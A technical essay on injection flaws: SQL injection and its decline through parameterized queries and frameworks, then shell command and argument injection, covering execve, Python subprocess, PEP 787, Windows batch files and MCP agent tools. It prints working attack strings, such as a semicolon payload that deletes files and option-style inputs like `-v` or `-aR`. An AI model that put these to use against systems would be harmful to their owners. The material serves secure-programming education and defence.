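The database refuses a `DELETE` issued by `shop`, whether the programmer bound the value or an attacker injected the whole statement, unless `shop` has the right to delete from some other source. Restricting privileges also limits the damage when a query is open to injection. PHP's manual gives the example of a site that connects to Microsoft SQL Server as `sa`, the administrator. An attacker who injects SQL there could create an account on the machine itself, if the database service has sufficient privileges. The manual recommends binding all data but warns that parameterized queries alone don't entirely prevent SQL injection.

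These privileges apply to the account the website uses, which is usually the same for every visitor. If `shop` may delete customers, the grant alone doesn't distinguish customer 4127's request from a legitimate one by customer 4128. The programmer has to add that check, for example by ignoring the number in the form and binding the logged-in customer's number instead. PostgreSQL can also enforce such a rule through policies that limit which rows an account may see or change, but the website then has to tell the database which customer it is acting for.

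## How did parameterized queries become normal practice, and did SQL injection end?

In 1997, a year before the *Phrack* article first publicly described SQL injection, Java's standard database interface, JDBC, already offered prepared statements, which keep values separate from query text. Their main attraction then was speed, because a database can parse a query once and run it many times. Most programmers took another decade or more to adopt them, largely because their tools made it just as easy to paste values into the query text.

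### Drivers and frameworks

PHP's original functions for MySQL accepted a query only as a finished string, so programmers who used them had to escape values. Newer functions with placeholders arrived in 2004, around the time MySQL gained prepared statements. PHP kept the old functions until version 7, at the end of 2015, so for eleven years a beginner could follow an old tutorial and never see a placeholder.

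Even a driver with placeholders usually accepts a pasted query as well. In Python the two can look almost the same:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT id FROM customers WHERE name = '%s'" % surname)
cursor.execute("SELECT id FROM customers WHERE name = %s", (surname,))
```

The first line inserts the surname into the query, and the second passes it to the driver separately. Both find Smith, so a programmer who tests with ordinary names has no reason to prefer the second.

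Libraries that generate queries changed this, because most programmers no longer had to write SQL themselves. An object-relational mapper, or ORM, lets a program treat database rows as objects in its own language. In Django, a Python framework for building websites, the same search is `Customer.objects.filter(name=surname)`, and Django writes the query and passes the surname as a parameter. The security company Invicti points out that adopting an ORM is a software design decision and not a security measure in itself. That may have helped parameterized queries spread, since programmers who had never heard of injection still had a reason to use an ORM.

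By January 2026, frameworks were so common that SQL injection "almost requires additional effort from the developers to introduce", according to NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), which was written by penetration testers. Developers usually introduce it by going outside the framework. ORMs let programmers write raw SQL for queries that the library expresses badly, such as a complicated report, and programmers can still paste values into that SQL.

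A framework can also contain the flaw itself. Drupal, a widely used system for running websites, has a database library meant to prevent SQL injection. In May 2026 Drupal (2026) announced a "highly critical" flaw in that library, which let attackers inject SQL into sites that use PostgreSQL. The security company Corgea traced it to the way the library names its placeholders. In simplified form, a search for two names becomes `name IN (:name_0, :name_1)`, where 0 and 1 are the keys of the list that holds the names. PHP lets a visitor choose the keys of a list submitted to a website, so a key containing SQL ended up in the query text, even though the library bound the values correctly. Drupal had fixed a flaw of the same kind in 2014.

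Code scanners look for the pasted queries that remain. A typical scanner follows outside text through the code from where it enters the program, such as a web form. If the text reaches a function that runs SQL without passing through a placeholder, the scanner raises a warning. Because it doesn't run the code, it has to approximate. It may lose track of a value that the site stores and reuses later, as in Anley's second-order attack, or flag a harmless query. Scanners helped most at companies that refused code with open warnings, because programmers could otherwise ignore them.

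### The MOVEit breach and the 2024 alert

In May 2023 the criminal group CL0P began exploiting a SQL injection flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a product for exchanging files. The breach affected thousands of organisations, according to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). These organisations had not written the faulty query and could not have fixed it. In response, CISA and the FBI published an alert in March 2024. It refers only to a "managed file transfer application", which Phillips's *SQL Injection Vulnerability* identifies as MOVEit.

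The 2024 CISA and FBI alert, *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems*, recommends parameterized queries and rejects sanitization, which includes both escaping and filtering. Sanitization may stop some attacks, but the agencies call it "brittle" and "difficult to enforce at scale" and say it "frequently can be bypassed". The GBK attack is an example of the brittleness, and the forgotten call is an example of the difficulty of enforcement.

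The agencies attribute SQL injection to developers' "inattention to security best practices", but most of their advice is for executives. They want manufacturers to review their code formally, provide libraries "that make the secure route the default one", and check for pasted queries whenever a programmer proposes a change. The aim is to keep one developer's error from exposing millions of people's data. This advice is better than the diagnosis, because telling programmers to pay more attention does little about the occasional slip in a large program.

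The alert had no legal force, and its effect is hard to see. In August 2026 CISA published a review of the vulnerabilities of the previous two fiscal years. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports that 41.5% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue of those known to have been exploited fall into "stubborn weaknesses", types of flaw that have appeared on an annual list of the worst nearly every year since 2019. SQL injection is one of them. CISA blames organisational culture, not technical difficulty. Help Net Security objects that the review doesn't address why years of voluntary pledges by vendors achieved so little.

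### Query text that only a programmer can write

Ordinary drivers can't check the query text for an attacker's input because they receive it as a string that doesn't record who wrote each part.

Christoph Kern and colleagues at Google dealt with this by changing their database library to accept query text only as a special type, a trusted SQL string. A program can create a trusted string from text that appears literally in the source code, or by joining trusted strings together. Text that arrives while the program is running, such as a surname from a web form, can't become one by normal means. A programmer who forgets the rule therefore gets an error when compiling the program. Some programs need an exception, such as a tool that lets staff type their own queries. Google provides separate conversion functions for these cases and restricts who may use them, so security reviewers need to check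 only the few places where they appear.

Python gained a similar feature in version 3.11, in 2022. PEP 675, the proposal behind it, added a type called `LiteralString` for text built only from literals in the source code. A library's author uses it to describe the query parameter:

```python
from typing import LiteralString

def run(query: LiteralString, values: tuple[str, ...]) -> None: ...

def find(surname: str, newest: bool) -> None:
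    query = "SELECT id FROM customers WHERE name = %s"
    if newest:
        query += " ORDER BY created DESC"
    run(query, (surname,))                                          # accepted

    run(f"SELECT id FROM customers WHERE name = '{surname}'", ())   # rejected
```

A type checker works out the type of each expression without running the code. The variable `query` starts as a literal, and the sort order added to it is also a literal, so the result is still a `LiteralString`. The checker accepts it even though the sort order isn't chosen until the program runs. In the last line, `surname` is an ordinary string, so the whole text becomes an ordinary string, and the checker reports that `run` doesn't accept it. It reports this whether the surname is Smith or an attack, even if the programmer escaped it first.

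The rule also rejects some harmless queries, such as one that reads a table name from the company's own configuration file. Python ignores the types when it runs a program, so `LiteralString` protects only teams that use a checker and treat its errors as binding. Pyright enforces the type, but mypy, another popular checker, long treated it as an ordinary string. A programmer can also silence the error with a comment, though such comments are easier to search for than pasted queries.

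Both approaches check the one condition that prepared statements leave to the programmer, without changing what the database does. This check is much simpler than a scanner's because it only has to determine where the query text came from.

### Rare or persistent?

Official bodies disagree about how common SQL injection still is. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote in the blog post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, that a decade of breaches led to better defaults, and that the flaw is "now rarely seen in websites". In 2024, CISA and the FBI had called it "a persistent class of defect in commercial software products".

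The most prominent ranking seems to support CISA and the FBI. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) places SQL injection second, up from third the year before. The ranking draws on 39,080 CVE records, which are public entries for individual vulnerabilities. According to the Japanese outlet @IT, in *「認可の欠落」が4位に急浮上 「最も危険な脆弱性Top 25」MITREが公開* (2026), the records date from June 2024 to June 2025, and MITRE scores each type of weakness by frequency and severity. SQL injection scored 28.72, a little under half the score of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page that other people open.

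The rise from third to second is weak evidence of how common the flaw is. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports that SQL injection records grew by almost 1,000 in a year, but that most types of weakness grew because people published more records overall. MITRE also changed its method between the two editions.

CVE records also mostly leave out the websites that David C has in mind. A record describes a flaw in software that other people install, such as a WordPress plugin. If a shop finds SQL injection in code written only for its own site, it fixes the code and usually publishes nothing. Alec Summers, who leads the project at MITRE, says in Help Net Security's *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns instead of patching one bug* (2026) that many vulnerabilities in such unpublished software never get a CVE number. So SQL injection could disappear from most websites while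 the number of records kept rising.

OWASP's figures bear more directly on the NCSC's claim because they count applications rather than published flaws. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) uses test results that security companies contributed for over 2.8 million applications. OWASP counts the share of applications with at least one instance of a weakness, so an application with 4,000 pasted queries counts the same as one with four. It describes SQL injection as "low frequency/high impact", which fits the NCSC's account.

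The injection category's fall from third to fifth in OWASP's list is weaker evidence of a decline in SQL injection than it appears. The category fell because misconfiguration and software supply chain failures moved past it, while its position relative to its old neighbours stayed the same. It also combines SQL injection with 37 other weaknesses, including cross-site scripting, which is far more common. The results mostly reflect what automated tests can find, which probably favours simple cases over second-order ones.

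SQL injection flaws still turn up in products. In 2026, a GCVE database listed about 28,600 records tagged as SQL injection, covering all years. One of that year's additions was a flaw in how FacturaScripts, an accounting program, handles sort order, a part of the query that placeholders can't protect. In August, attackers were exploiting a SQL injection flaw in Metabase, a tool for analysing company data, before its maker had a fix. SC Media's *CISA adds Metabase, Windows and Cisco Secure Firewall flaws to exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the flaw gave them administrator access without logging in.

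The two accounts are mostly compatible. An ordinary website built on a current framework is now unlikely to contain SQL injection, although David C gives no figures and OWASP gives only a label. Commercial and open-source products still contain it often enough to matter, and a single flaw, like the one in MOVEit, can reach every organisation that installed the product.

### The mechanism and the default

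David C dates the peak of SQL injection to about six years after 2004, by which time even MySQL had prepared statements. Having the mechanism available was therefore not enough to bring a quick decline. Part of the delay reflects the growth of the web, since many more sites were using SQL by the peak, so we can't tell from the dates alone how much of the problem came from slow adoption.

PHP's magic quotes were a default, so they reached programmers who had never heard of injection, which prepared statements in an optional library could not do. But the protection was unreliable. Frameworks succeeded by combining a sound mechanism with that reach, giving programmers parameterized queries by default.

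Defaults probably account for most of the decline in SQL injection, though they worked only because parameterized queries were reliable enough to be the default. The remaining cases fit this explanation fairly well, since raw SQL inside a framework, a sort order and a template in PDO all leave the programmer to put text into the query by hand. Google's types and `LiteralString` go further than a default because they also make unsafe queries harder to write. They work best in a company that controls its own libraries and can reject code that fails the check, whereas a maker of small plugins has nobody to enforce it.

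The Drupal flaw shows the risk of relying on a shared default. A mistake in one library exposed sites whose own programmers had done nothing wrong. Because the sites shared that library, a single release could fix them all, provided their owners installed it.

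## Is an argument list the shell's equivalent of a prepared statement?

Unix programs have been able to start one another without a shell since the 1970s, but many programmers have never used this method directly. In 2020 one of them asked on Security Stack Exchange why terminal commands had no counterpart to parameterized queries. The asker had to put titles typed by users into a command that generated PDF reports, and worried that a bug in the escaping function would let a title run other commands. The author of one answer knew of no operating system or shell designed to run a command in two steps, first parsing it and then filling in the data. OWASP's *Parameterized Command Interface*, a wiki entry abandoned in 2016, defines an interface that keeps parameters separate from the command, but its only example is Java's prepared statement.

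### What execve receives

On Linux and other Unix-like systems, a program starts another through a system call named `execve`. According to the Linux Programmer's Manual's *execve(2)*, the call takes a path, an array of argument strings and an array of environment strings. For the search half of the TODO command, they might be:

```
path:         /usr/bin/grep
arguments:    "grep", "-rn", "TODO", "src"
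environment:  "HOME=/home/ada", "LANG=en_GB.UTF-8"
```

A shell makes this call at the end of its work, but any other program can make it directly.

The kernel copies the argument strings to the new program without looking for spaces, quotation marks or semicolons. Each string ends at a zero byte, so an argument can hold any byte except that one. PostgreSQL's Bind message uses a length field to mark where each value ends. Python won't start a program if an argument contains a zero byte, which prevents a mix-up like the one in PDO's Firebird driver.

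The kernel interprets the path and, if the file is a script, its first line, but not the arguments. That line, such as `#!/bin/sh`, names the interpreter to start, and the kernel passes that interpreter the script's name followed by the original arguments. A shell may therefore run even though the caller did not request one, but it reads its code from the script file and receives the arguments as data.

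The kernel also passes environment variables to a program intact, but the program can still treat their values as code. Until 2014, Bash read certain environment values as function definitions and ran any commands that followed the definition. This flaw, called Shellshock, let attackers run commands on web servers that passed visitors' data to Bash in the environment.

### A string and a list in Python

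Python's `subprocess` module can start a program either way. Suppose a web page lets visitors search a project's notes, and the visitor's text is in the variable `word`:

```python
subprocess.run("grep -rn " + word + " src", shell=True)
subprocess.run(["grep", "-rn", word, "src"])
```

Both lines find `TODO`. Now suppose a visitor types `TODO src; rm notes.txt #`. In the first line, Python starts the shell `sh` with the option `-c`, which makes a shell run the next string as a script. The script is:

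```
grep -rn TODO src; rm notes.txt # src
```

The shell searches `src`, deletes `notes.txt` and ignores the rest as a comment. In the second line, `grep` receives four strings, and the third is everything the visitor typed, so it searches for that whole phrase and finds nothing. OpenDev's *Use subprocess securely* makes the same comparison with `ping`, a program that tests network connections. In the string version, a visitor can follow the address with a command that deletes files, while in the list version `ping` gets the whole text as one address.

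In both cases, Python calls `execve` and the kernel passes on the visitor's text unchanged. The first case is dangerous because the program that receives the text is a shell, which interprets it as code.

A list is therefore no protection if one of its items is shell code built by pasting. Semgrep's *Command injection prevention for Python*, a guide from the maker of a code scanner, gives this as an example of what to avoid:

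```python
subprocess.run(["bash", "-c", "myCommand myArg1 " + input_value])
```

Python programmers can lose arguments by combining a list with `shell=True`. On Unix, the shell then runs only the first item as its script and treats the others as parameters of the shell itself. Murray (2017), in *Explain why it is recommended to pass args as a string*, ran a small script this way with the arguments `spam` and `eggs`, and the script received neither.

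In July 2024, four months after their alert on SQL injection, CISA and the FBI published one on operating system command injection. Attackers had been exploiting these flaws in network devices, which Cybersecurity Dive identified as products from Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks. CISA's *Secure by Design Alert* recommends that programmers use a built-in function where one exists. In Python, for example, `os.mkdir()` creates a folder without starting another program. Where no such function exists, the alert recommends passing the command and its arguments as a list, as in `subprocess.run(["mkdir", user_input])`. The agencies also want manufacturers to reject any proposed change that uses `os.system`, `shell=True` or a plain string in `subprocess.run`.

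The July alert is less consistent than the March one. In March the agencies called sanitization brittle, but in July they blamed the flaws on manufacturers' failure to "properly validate and sanitize user input" and recommended sanitizing input as well as separating it from the command. Some checking is still necessary with an argument list, since a folder name can point somewhere the programmer didn't intend. But separation is what prevents the injection, and the alert would have been clearer if it had distinguished separation from sanitization.

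Scanners can enforce the list form. CodeQL's Java rule *Building a command line with string concatenation* flags concatenated commands as errors and recommends an array of strings. As of spring 2025, Python's type checkers did not flag such commands, because the standard type definitions for `subprocess` accepted any string. A participant in the discussion of *PEP 787*, a Python proposal discussed below, suggested using `LiteralString` in those definitions, as some database libraries do.

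### What the list lacks

An argument list keeps each value whole, so the visitor's text can't start a second command, redirect output to a file or split into two arguments. Like a bound parameter, it does this for every possible value without escaping.

The programmer has to split the command into arguments instead, which is easy to get wrong. Another answer on Security Stack Exchange recommended the list form and illustrated it with a Perl call that passed `--format custom` to PostgreSQL's backup program, `pg_dump`, as a single item. `pg_dump` would reject the item as an unknown option, because nothing between Perl and `pg_dump` splits it at the space. The mistake causes an error rather than a security hole, which is a good property for an interface.

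A prepared statement protects against more than an argument list does, because the database parses the template before it receives the values. `execve` does no such parsing. It passes all the strings to the program together, without marking which ones the programmer wrote and which one a visitor typed. `grep` then parses the strings for options and may treat a visitor's `-v` as one. This is called argument injection, and an argument list alone doesn't prevent it.

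The answer about two steps was therefore right about `execve` in the narrow sense that the call separates the parts of a command but has no step that fixes their meaning in advance. A shell can supply that step if the programmer gives it a script that never changes.

### A fixed script with separate values

A list can't express the pipe in `grep -rn TODO src | wc -l`, since the pipe is an instruction to the shell. The programmer can write the pipe into a fixed script and pass the visitor's text separately:

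```python
script = 'grep -rn "$1" src | wc -l'
subprocess.run(["sh", "-c", script, "sh", word])
```

The shell numbers the strings that come after the script as positional parameters. The first becomes `$0`, which the shell uses as its own name in error messages, and the next becomes `$1`. Sun (2017) demonstrated this on Python's bug tracker, in *Explain why it is recommended to pass args as a string*, with the script `echo $0, $1` and the values `spam` and `eggs`, which printed `spam, eggs`.

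Suppose the visitor again types `TODO src; rm notes.txt #`. The shell then works as follows:

1. It takes the string after `-c` as its script and stores the visitor's text as `$1`.
2. It divides the script into words and operators. The only operator is the pipe. The visitor's semicolon isn't in the script, so the shell doesn't encounter it here.
3. It parses the result as two commands joined by a pipe.
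4. It replaces `$1` with the visitor's text. Because of the double quotes, it doesn't split the text at spaces or match file names in it.
5. It removes the double quotes that the programmer wrote, leaves any quotation marks in the visitor's text alone, and starts `grep` with four strings.

The shell never returns to the second step after the fourth, so the visitor's semicolon remains an ordinary character. In a long script the shell parses and runs one command at a time, but it still determines each command's structure before inserting values.

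This is the closest match to a prepared statement that an ordinary Unix system offers:

| Prepared statement | Argument list | Fixed script given to `sh -c` |
|---|---|---|
| Query template | The program's path and the arguments the programmer wrote | The script |
| Placeholder, `$1` | A position in the list | `"$1"`, in double quotes |
| Bound value | The string in that position | A string after the script |
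| Database parser | None, though the started program interprets its own arguments | The shell's parser |
| Structure fixed | Only when the started program reads the list | Before the shell inserts the value |

The shell's version is weaker in one respect, because the programmer has to remember to put double quotes around `$1`. Without them, the shell can turn `$1` into several arguments. If the script were `grep -rn $1 src | wc -l`, a visitor could type `root /etc/passwd`, and `grep` would also search the file that lists the machine's accounts. This changes what the programmer's command does, though it doesn't let the visitor run a new one.

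The command `eval` removes the protection completely. It joins its arguments into one string and has the shell parse that string as a new script:

```
eval "grep -rn $1 src | wc -l"
```

The shell first inserts the visitor's text, as before. `eval` then sends the finished line back to the second step, where the shell treats the semicolon as an operator and deletes `notes.txt`. The stored procedure that pasted a bound surname into `EXECUTE` had the same flaw.

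### Quoting functions

Programmers who build the whole command as a string can escape the values instead, using `shlex.quote` in Python or `escapeshellarg` in PHP. *PEP 787* (Humrich and Coghlan, 2025) explains that `shlex.quote` treats letters, digits and a few marks such as the full stop and the hyphen as safe, and puts the whole value in single quotes if it contains any other character.

Within single quotes, a Unix shell treats every character literally up to the next single quote, so the apostrophe is the only problem. `shlex.quote` turns O'Brien into this:

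```
'O'"'"'Brien'
```

The shell reads `O`, an apostrophe in double quotes, and `Brien` as three quoted pieces. It joins them into one word because no spaces separate them.

This is sounder than most escaping for SQL. The function allows known safe characters and doesn't try to list the dangerous ones. It also adds the surrounding quotes itself, so a value can't end up without any, as numbers did in SQL queries. But the programmer still has to call it every time, and must not add quotes as well:

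```python
f"grep -rn '{shlex.quote(word)}' src"
```

If `word` is `TODO; rm notes.txt`, the shell receives this:

```
grep -rn ''TODO; rm notes.txt'' src
```

The programmer's first quote and the function's first quote form an empty string. The text after them is unquoted, so the semicolon ends the search command and `rm` runs.

The function also works only with shells that follow Unix quoting rules. Humrich and Coghlan ran the same Python program on Windows, where the shell is `cmd.exe`, and gave it a value containing an ampersand and a second, harmless command. `cmd.exe` doesn't treat single quotes as quotes, so it ran the second command.

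### Template strings and PEP 787

A Python programmer usually inserts a value into text with an f-string, such as `f"grep -rn {word} src"`. Python inserts the value immediately and produces an ordinary string, so a function that receives the string has no way to separate that value from the rest. *PEP 501* (Coghlan and Humrich, 2015) proposed a kind of string that would delay the insertion, partly to prevent injection into shell commands and SQL queries. They later withdrew it in favour of PEP 750, which added template strings, or t-strings, to Python 3.14 in October 2025.

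A t-string looks like an f-string with a different first letter, but it produces a `Template` object that stores the fixed text and the values as separate parts. The object holds what a prepared statement needs. A database library can replace each value with a placeholder and send the values separately. A library that starts programs could likewise build an argument list directly:

```python
from string.templatelib import Interpolation

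def to_list(template):
    args = []
    for part in template:
        if isinstance(part, Interpolation):
            args.append(str(part.value))    # one value, one argument
        else:
            args.extend(part.split())       # fixed text, split at spaces
    return args
```

For `t"grep -rn {word} src"`, this gives the same four strings as before, whatever `word` contains, because it splits only text that the programmer wrote. It's too simple for general use, since it would break `--file={name}` into two arguments and it ignores quotation marks in the fixed text.

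PEP 787 proposed that `subprocess` accept t-strings, and its sample code works differently. If the programmer doesn't ask for a shell, the important line is:

```python
args = shlex.split(shlex.sh(args))
```

`shlex.sh` is a new function that applies `shlex.quote` to each value and produces one string. `shlex.split` then divides that string into arguments, following the rules of a Unix shell. For the search, the steps are:

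| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| The t-string | `grep -rn`, then the value `TODO; rm notes.txt`, then `src` |
| After `shlex.sh` | `grep -rn 'TODO; rm notes.txt' src` |
| After `shlex.split` | `grep`, `-rn`, `TODO; rm notes.txt`, `src` |

The final list is correct, and no shell runs. But the code escapes a value that was already separate from the text, merges the two, and then relies on a second function to separate them again. This automates escaping but doesn't keep code and data separate throughout. With `shell=True`, the proposal skips the last step and passes the escaped string to a real shell, so it is a quoting function with a more convenient notation.

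Automatic escaping is still better than escaping by hand, because nobody can forget to do it. It goes wrong where the two functions' assumptions differ. A participant in the first discussion of *PEP 787* raised `t"cat '{dirpath}/{fname}'"`, where the programmer has put quotes around two values. If the folder is `my files`, the quotes that `shlex.quote` adds cancel the programmer's, and `cat` receives two arguments instead of one. A backslash in the fixed text also disappears, so the Windows path `a\c` becomes `ac`. The sample code for `shlex.sh` also contains an error. Its last line calls `shlex.join`, which would quote every part again and make the shell look for a program whose name ends in a space.

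Several participants wanted the command to be split into arguments before the values were inserted, which is the order a database uses. Others saw no need for the feature. One called the list "unquestionably the safest but also the clunkiest" form. Another warned that a programmer who typed `f` instead of `t` would silently reopen the security hole, because `subprocess` also accepts ordinary strings.

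Humrich and Coghlan deferred the proposal after these discussions. They had concluded that t-strings might offer the convenience of `shell=True` for complicated commands without involving a system shell, and planned to test this in an experimental library before submitting a revised draft for Python 3.15. The discussion went quiet in May 2025, and the proposal was still marked as deferred in August 2026. It isn't among the headline changes in Python 3.15, which is due on 9 October 2026. T-strings keep commands and values apart, but Python's standard library can't yet start a program from one.

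### One string on Windows

Windows has no counterpart to the argument array. A program starts another by calling `CreateProcess`, which takes all the arguments in a single string, and the new program splits that string itself. The Rust advisory *CVE-2024-24576* (Albini, 2024) explains that most programs follow the standard C library's splitting rules, so the results are mostly consistent.

Python and Rust still let programmers supply a list on Windows. The language escapes the items, joins them and passes on the finished string, much like PDO's emulation of prepared statements. The list approach works as long as the new program splits the string by the same rules the language used to build it.

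Batch files, which are scripts for `cmd.exe`, break that expectation. Microsoft's *MS14-019* (2014) notes that `CreateProcess` starts `cmd.exe` automatically when a program asks it to run a batch file, so a programmer who supplied an argument list gets a shell without requesting one. Most languages escaped a quotation mark by putting a backslash before it, but `cmd.exe` doesn't escape that way. A quotation mark in a value could therefore end the quoted text, and `cmd.exe` could run what followed as a command.

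The security researcher RyotaK, who described this in *BatBadBut* (2024), reported it to the maintainers of several languages, who published their responses together in April 2024. Haskell, Node.js, PHP and Rust changed their code. Erlang, Go, Python and Ruby changed their documentation, and Java's maintainers declined to fix it. The behaviour was old, and CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability reports, traced Microsoft's warnings about escaping arguments back to 2011.

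The Rust developers couldn't find a way to escape every value correctly for `cmd.exe`. They improved the escaping and made Rust return an error for any argument it can't escape safely, so programs can no longer pass some values to batch files. This was the right choice for an interface that promises to deliver arguments unchanged.

Their fix for the mismatch between how Rust and `cmd.exe` handled quotation marks had a gap. Rust applied the new rules only to files whose names ended in `.bat` or `.cmd`, but Windows ignores spaces and full stops at the end of a file name. A batch file named with an extra full stop therefore passed Rust's check as an ordinary program but still ran as a batch file. Rust 1.81.0 closed the gap in September 2024, according to the Rust Security Response WG's *Security advisory for the standard library (CVE-2024-43402)* (2024). Haskell's *process* (2024) advisory describes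 a follow-up fix for the same problem.

According to zooba in *subprocess security considerations needs a Windows-specific exception*, Python's security team decided against changing the code because Python couldn't safely detect and handle the case without causing new problems, including for people who start batch files on purpose. Python's documentation had promised that `subprocess` "will never implicitly call a system shell". In *gh-114539*, Dower changed this to a promise that the library will not implicitly *choose* to call one. eryksun (2018) had recommended such a warning six years earlier, because running a batch file directly carries the same risks as `shell=True`.

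Coding agents are likely to encounter this problem on Windows, where some common development tools, such as the JavaScript package manager npm, are batch files. Even if a harness starts npm's batch file with a list of separate arguments, those arguments still pass through `cmd.exe`. The Haskell advisory recommends not running batch files with untrusted arguments, or else rejecting any argument that contains special characters such as `&` and the double quotation mark.

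## What can a program still misread once no shell is involved?

A database parses the whole query template with a single grammar before any value arrives. Command-line programs share no such grammar, and each interprets its argument list by rules its developers chose. InformIT's *Arguments, Options, and the Environment*, a book chapter on C programming, describes interpreting these arguments as the first task of most programs. Starting `grep` without a shell avoids the shell's rules, but `grep` still applies its own rules to the list.

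### Searching for -v

POSIX names the parts of an argument list (The Open Group, 2013). Options begin with a hyphen and change what a program does. Some options take a value, called an option-argument. The remaining strings are operands, such as file names. In `grep -C 2 TODO src`, which prints two lines of context around each match, `-C` is an option, `2` is its option-argument, and `TODO` and `src` are operands.

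Suppose a visitor to the notes search wants to find every mention of the option `-v` and types exactly that. Python starts `grep` with the list `grep`, `-rn`, `-v`, `src`, and no shell is involved. GNU's version of `grep` handles the list like this:

| String | What the programmer intended | What `grep` does |
|---|---|---|
| `-rn` | Search folders and number the lines | The same |
| `-v` | The text to find | Reverses the search, so that it selects lines that don't match |
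| `src` | The folder to search | Uses `src` as the text to find |
| No more strings | | Searches the current folder, because the list names no other |

A visitor who searches for `-v` gets every line in the project that doesn't contain "src", including lines from files the programmer never meant to publish. An honest person can trigger this by accident, as with O'Brien. The fixed script `grep -rn "$1" src` has the same problem, because the double quotes keep `-v` in one piece and `grep` receives the same four strings.

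GNU's *Usage*, a chapter of the `grep` manual, gives two repairs:

```python
subprocess.run(["grep", "-rn", "--", word, "src"])
subprocess.run(["grep", "-rn", "-e", word, "src"])
```

The string `--` marks the end of the options, so `grep` treats every string after it as an operand, even one that begins with a hyphen. The `-e` option makes `grep` use the next string as the pattern, whatever it contains. If the visitor also chooses the folder, `-e` is not enough because it protects only the pattern, whereas `--` protects every string after it.

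Putting the visitor's value last doesn't stop a program from reading it as an option. GNU programs usually accept options after operands by reordering the argument list, as the GNU C library manual explains. Setting an environment variable turns the reordering off, so programs can interpret the same list differently on two machines.

The `--` separator also doesn't remove every special meaning. If a visitor names a file `-`, GNU `grep` reads standard input instead of the file, even after `--`. Writing `./-` avoids this. `grep` also still interprets the pattern as a regular expression, in which a full stop matches any character, much as a percent sign is a wildcard in SQL's `LIKE`. The `-F` option makes `grep` search for the literal text.

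### Argument injection

The `-v` search is a case of argument injection, in which a program interprets a value as an option. MITRE's catalogue entry for this weakness, *CWE-88*, defines it more broadly as a failure to delimit the intended arguments in a command, which includes a shell splitting a pasted value at a space. MITRE rates argument lists as a highly effective remedy, which is right for splitting but too high a rating for leading hyphens.

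In an example from MITRE, a Perl program lists a file with `ls -l` and accepts only names made of letters, digits, underscores and hyphens, so no semicolon or space can get through. An attacker submits `-aR`, which passes the check, but `ls` treats it as options and lists the whole directory and everything below it. Starting `ls` from an argument list would not prevent this, because `-aR` is already a single argument. MITRE suggests adding `--` or requiring the first character to be a letter or number.

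Some old cases were much worse. The `login` program's `-f` option skips authentication. A remote login service in the Solaris 10 and 11 operating systems passed a value from the client to `login`, so an attacker who sent a value beginning with `-f` could enter certain accounts without a password. In 2016, PHPMailer, a library for sending email from websites, turned out to have a subtler flaw. It checked that the sender's address followed the rules for email addresses, but then passed it to a mail program that interpreted it by different rules. A valid address may contain spaces, and an attacker could use them to add options that wrote files and ran programs.

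Typed agent tools have needed fixes for argument injection too, because a field named "branch" and declared as text can still hold an option such as `-v`. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets programs called servers offer tools to a model, with named fields in place of a command line. The MCP project's own Git server copied one field, meant for a reference such as a branch name, into Git's argument list. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1622* records that a value that looked like an option could make Git overwrite files. The fixed release rejects values that begin with a hyphen and confirms that Git recognises the value as a reference. A server for Kubernetes, a system for managing groups of machines, needed a similar fix in version 3.9.0 because attackers could get past its check for dangerous options, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-61459* (2026).

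### Programs that don't honour the separator

A harness could try to solve the problem once by adding `--` before every value. POSIX largely supports this. Under Guideline 10 of its syntax rules, programs should accept `--` as the end of the options. The Open Group (2024) requires this even of standard programs that take no options, because a system may add its own options, which someone writing a script elsewhere can't anticipate.

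But several common programs don't treat `--` as the end of options. Bash Hackers Wiki's *End of Options* names `echo` and `test`. `echo` prints the two hyphens like any other text, and `test`, which evaluates conditions, needs strings such as `-f` as part of the condition.

`find`, which searches for files, causes more trouble. Its arguments are the folders to search followed by an expression, as in `find src -name '*.c'`. It treats the first string that begins with a hyphen as the start of the expression, so it can't accept a folder written as `-old`. *Starting points*, in GNU's manual for `find`, says that `--` "does not really work" here and recommends writing `./-old` or a full path. The POSIX text for `find`, which Arch Linux reprints, leaves the behaviour unspecified when the first operand begins with a hyphen.

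Versions of `find` also differ in whether they accept `--`. Dekker (2018), in *[BUG] 'find' does not support '--'*, reported that `find` in BusyBox, a compact replacement for the standard programs that is common in small containers, rejected it with an error.

Git uses `--` to separate revisions from file names. `git diff HEAD --` compares the files with the last commit, and `git diff -- HEAD` shows changes to a file called `HEAD`. Because `--` already has that role, it can't also separate options from revisions, so Git provides `--end-of-options` for that.

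The meaning of an argument list can also change from one release to the next. Until 2010, `git grep --` followed by a word searched for two hyphens in a place named by that word. King (2010), in *accept "git grep -- pattern"*, changed Git to search for the word instead, as most people would expect. A checker written for the old rule would then have misread the command.

### Arguments that are programs

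The separator only settles whether a string is an option. Some programs expect one of their ordinary arguments to be code:

```
awk '{ print $1 }' visits.log
```

`awk` receives three strings, and the second is a short program that prints the first column of each line. An `awk` program can also write files and run shell commands. In POSIX, the descriptions of standard utilities that have their own procedural languages include an extra section. Shells and languages such as Python and Perl can also take a program as an argument, usually after `-c` or `-e`. In `grep`, `-e` introduces a pattern, not code, so a checker can't classify an option without knowing which program will receive it.

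If a programmer pastes a visitor's text into an `awk` program, the visitor can inject code, just as they could in a query built that way. Most of these languages, like the shell, let the programmer keep the code fixed and pass the values separately. Python, for example, puts any strings that follow the code into a list called `sys.argv`, where the code can use them as data.

Other programs take a whole command as their arguments. `find` can start another program for the files it finds:

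```
find src -name '*.c' -exec grep -H TODO '{}' +
```

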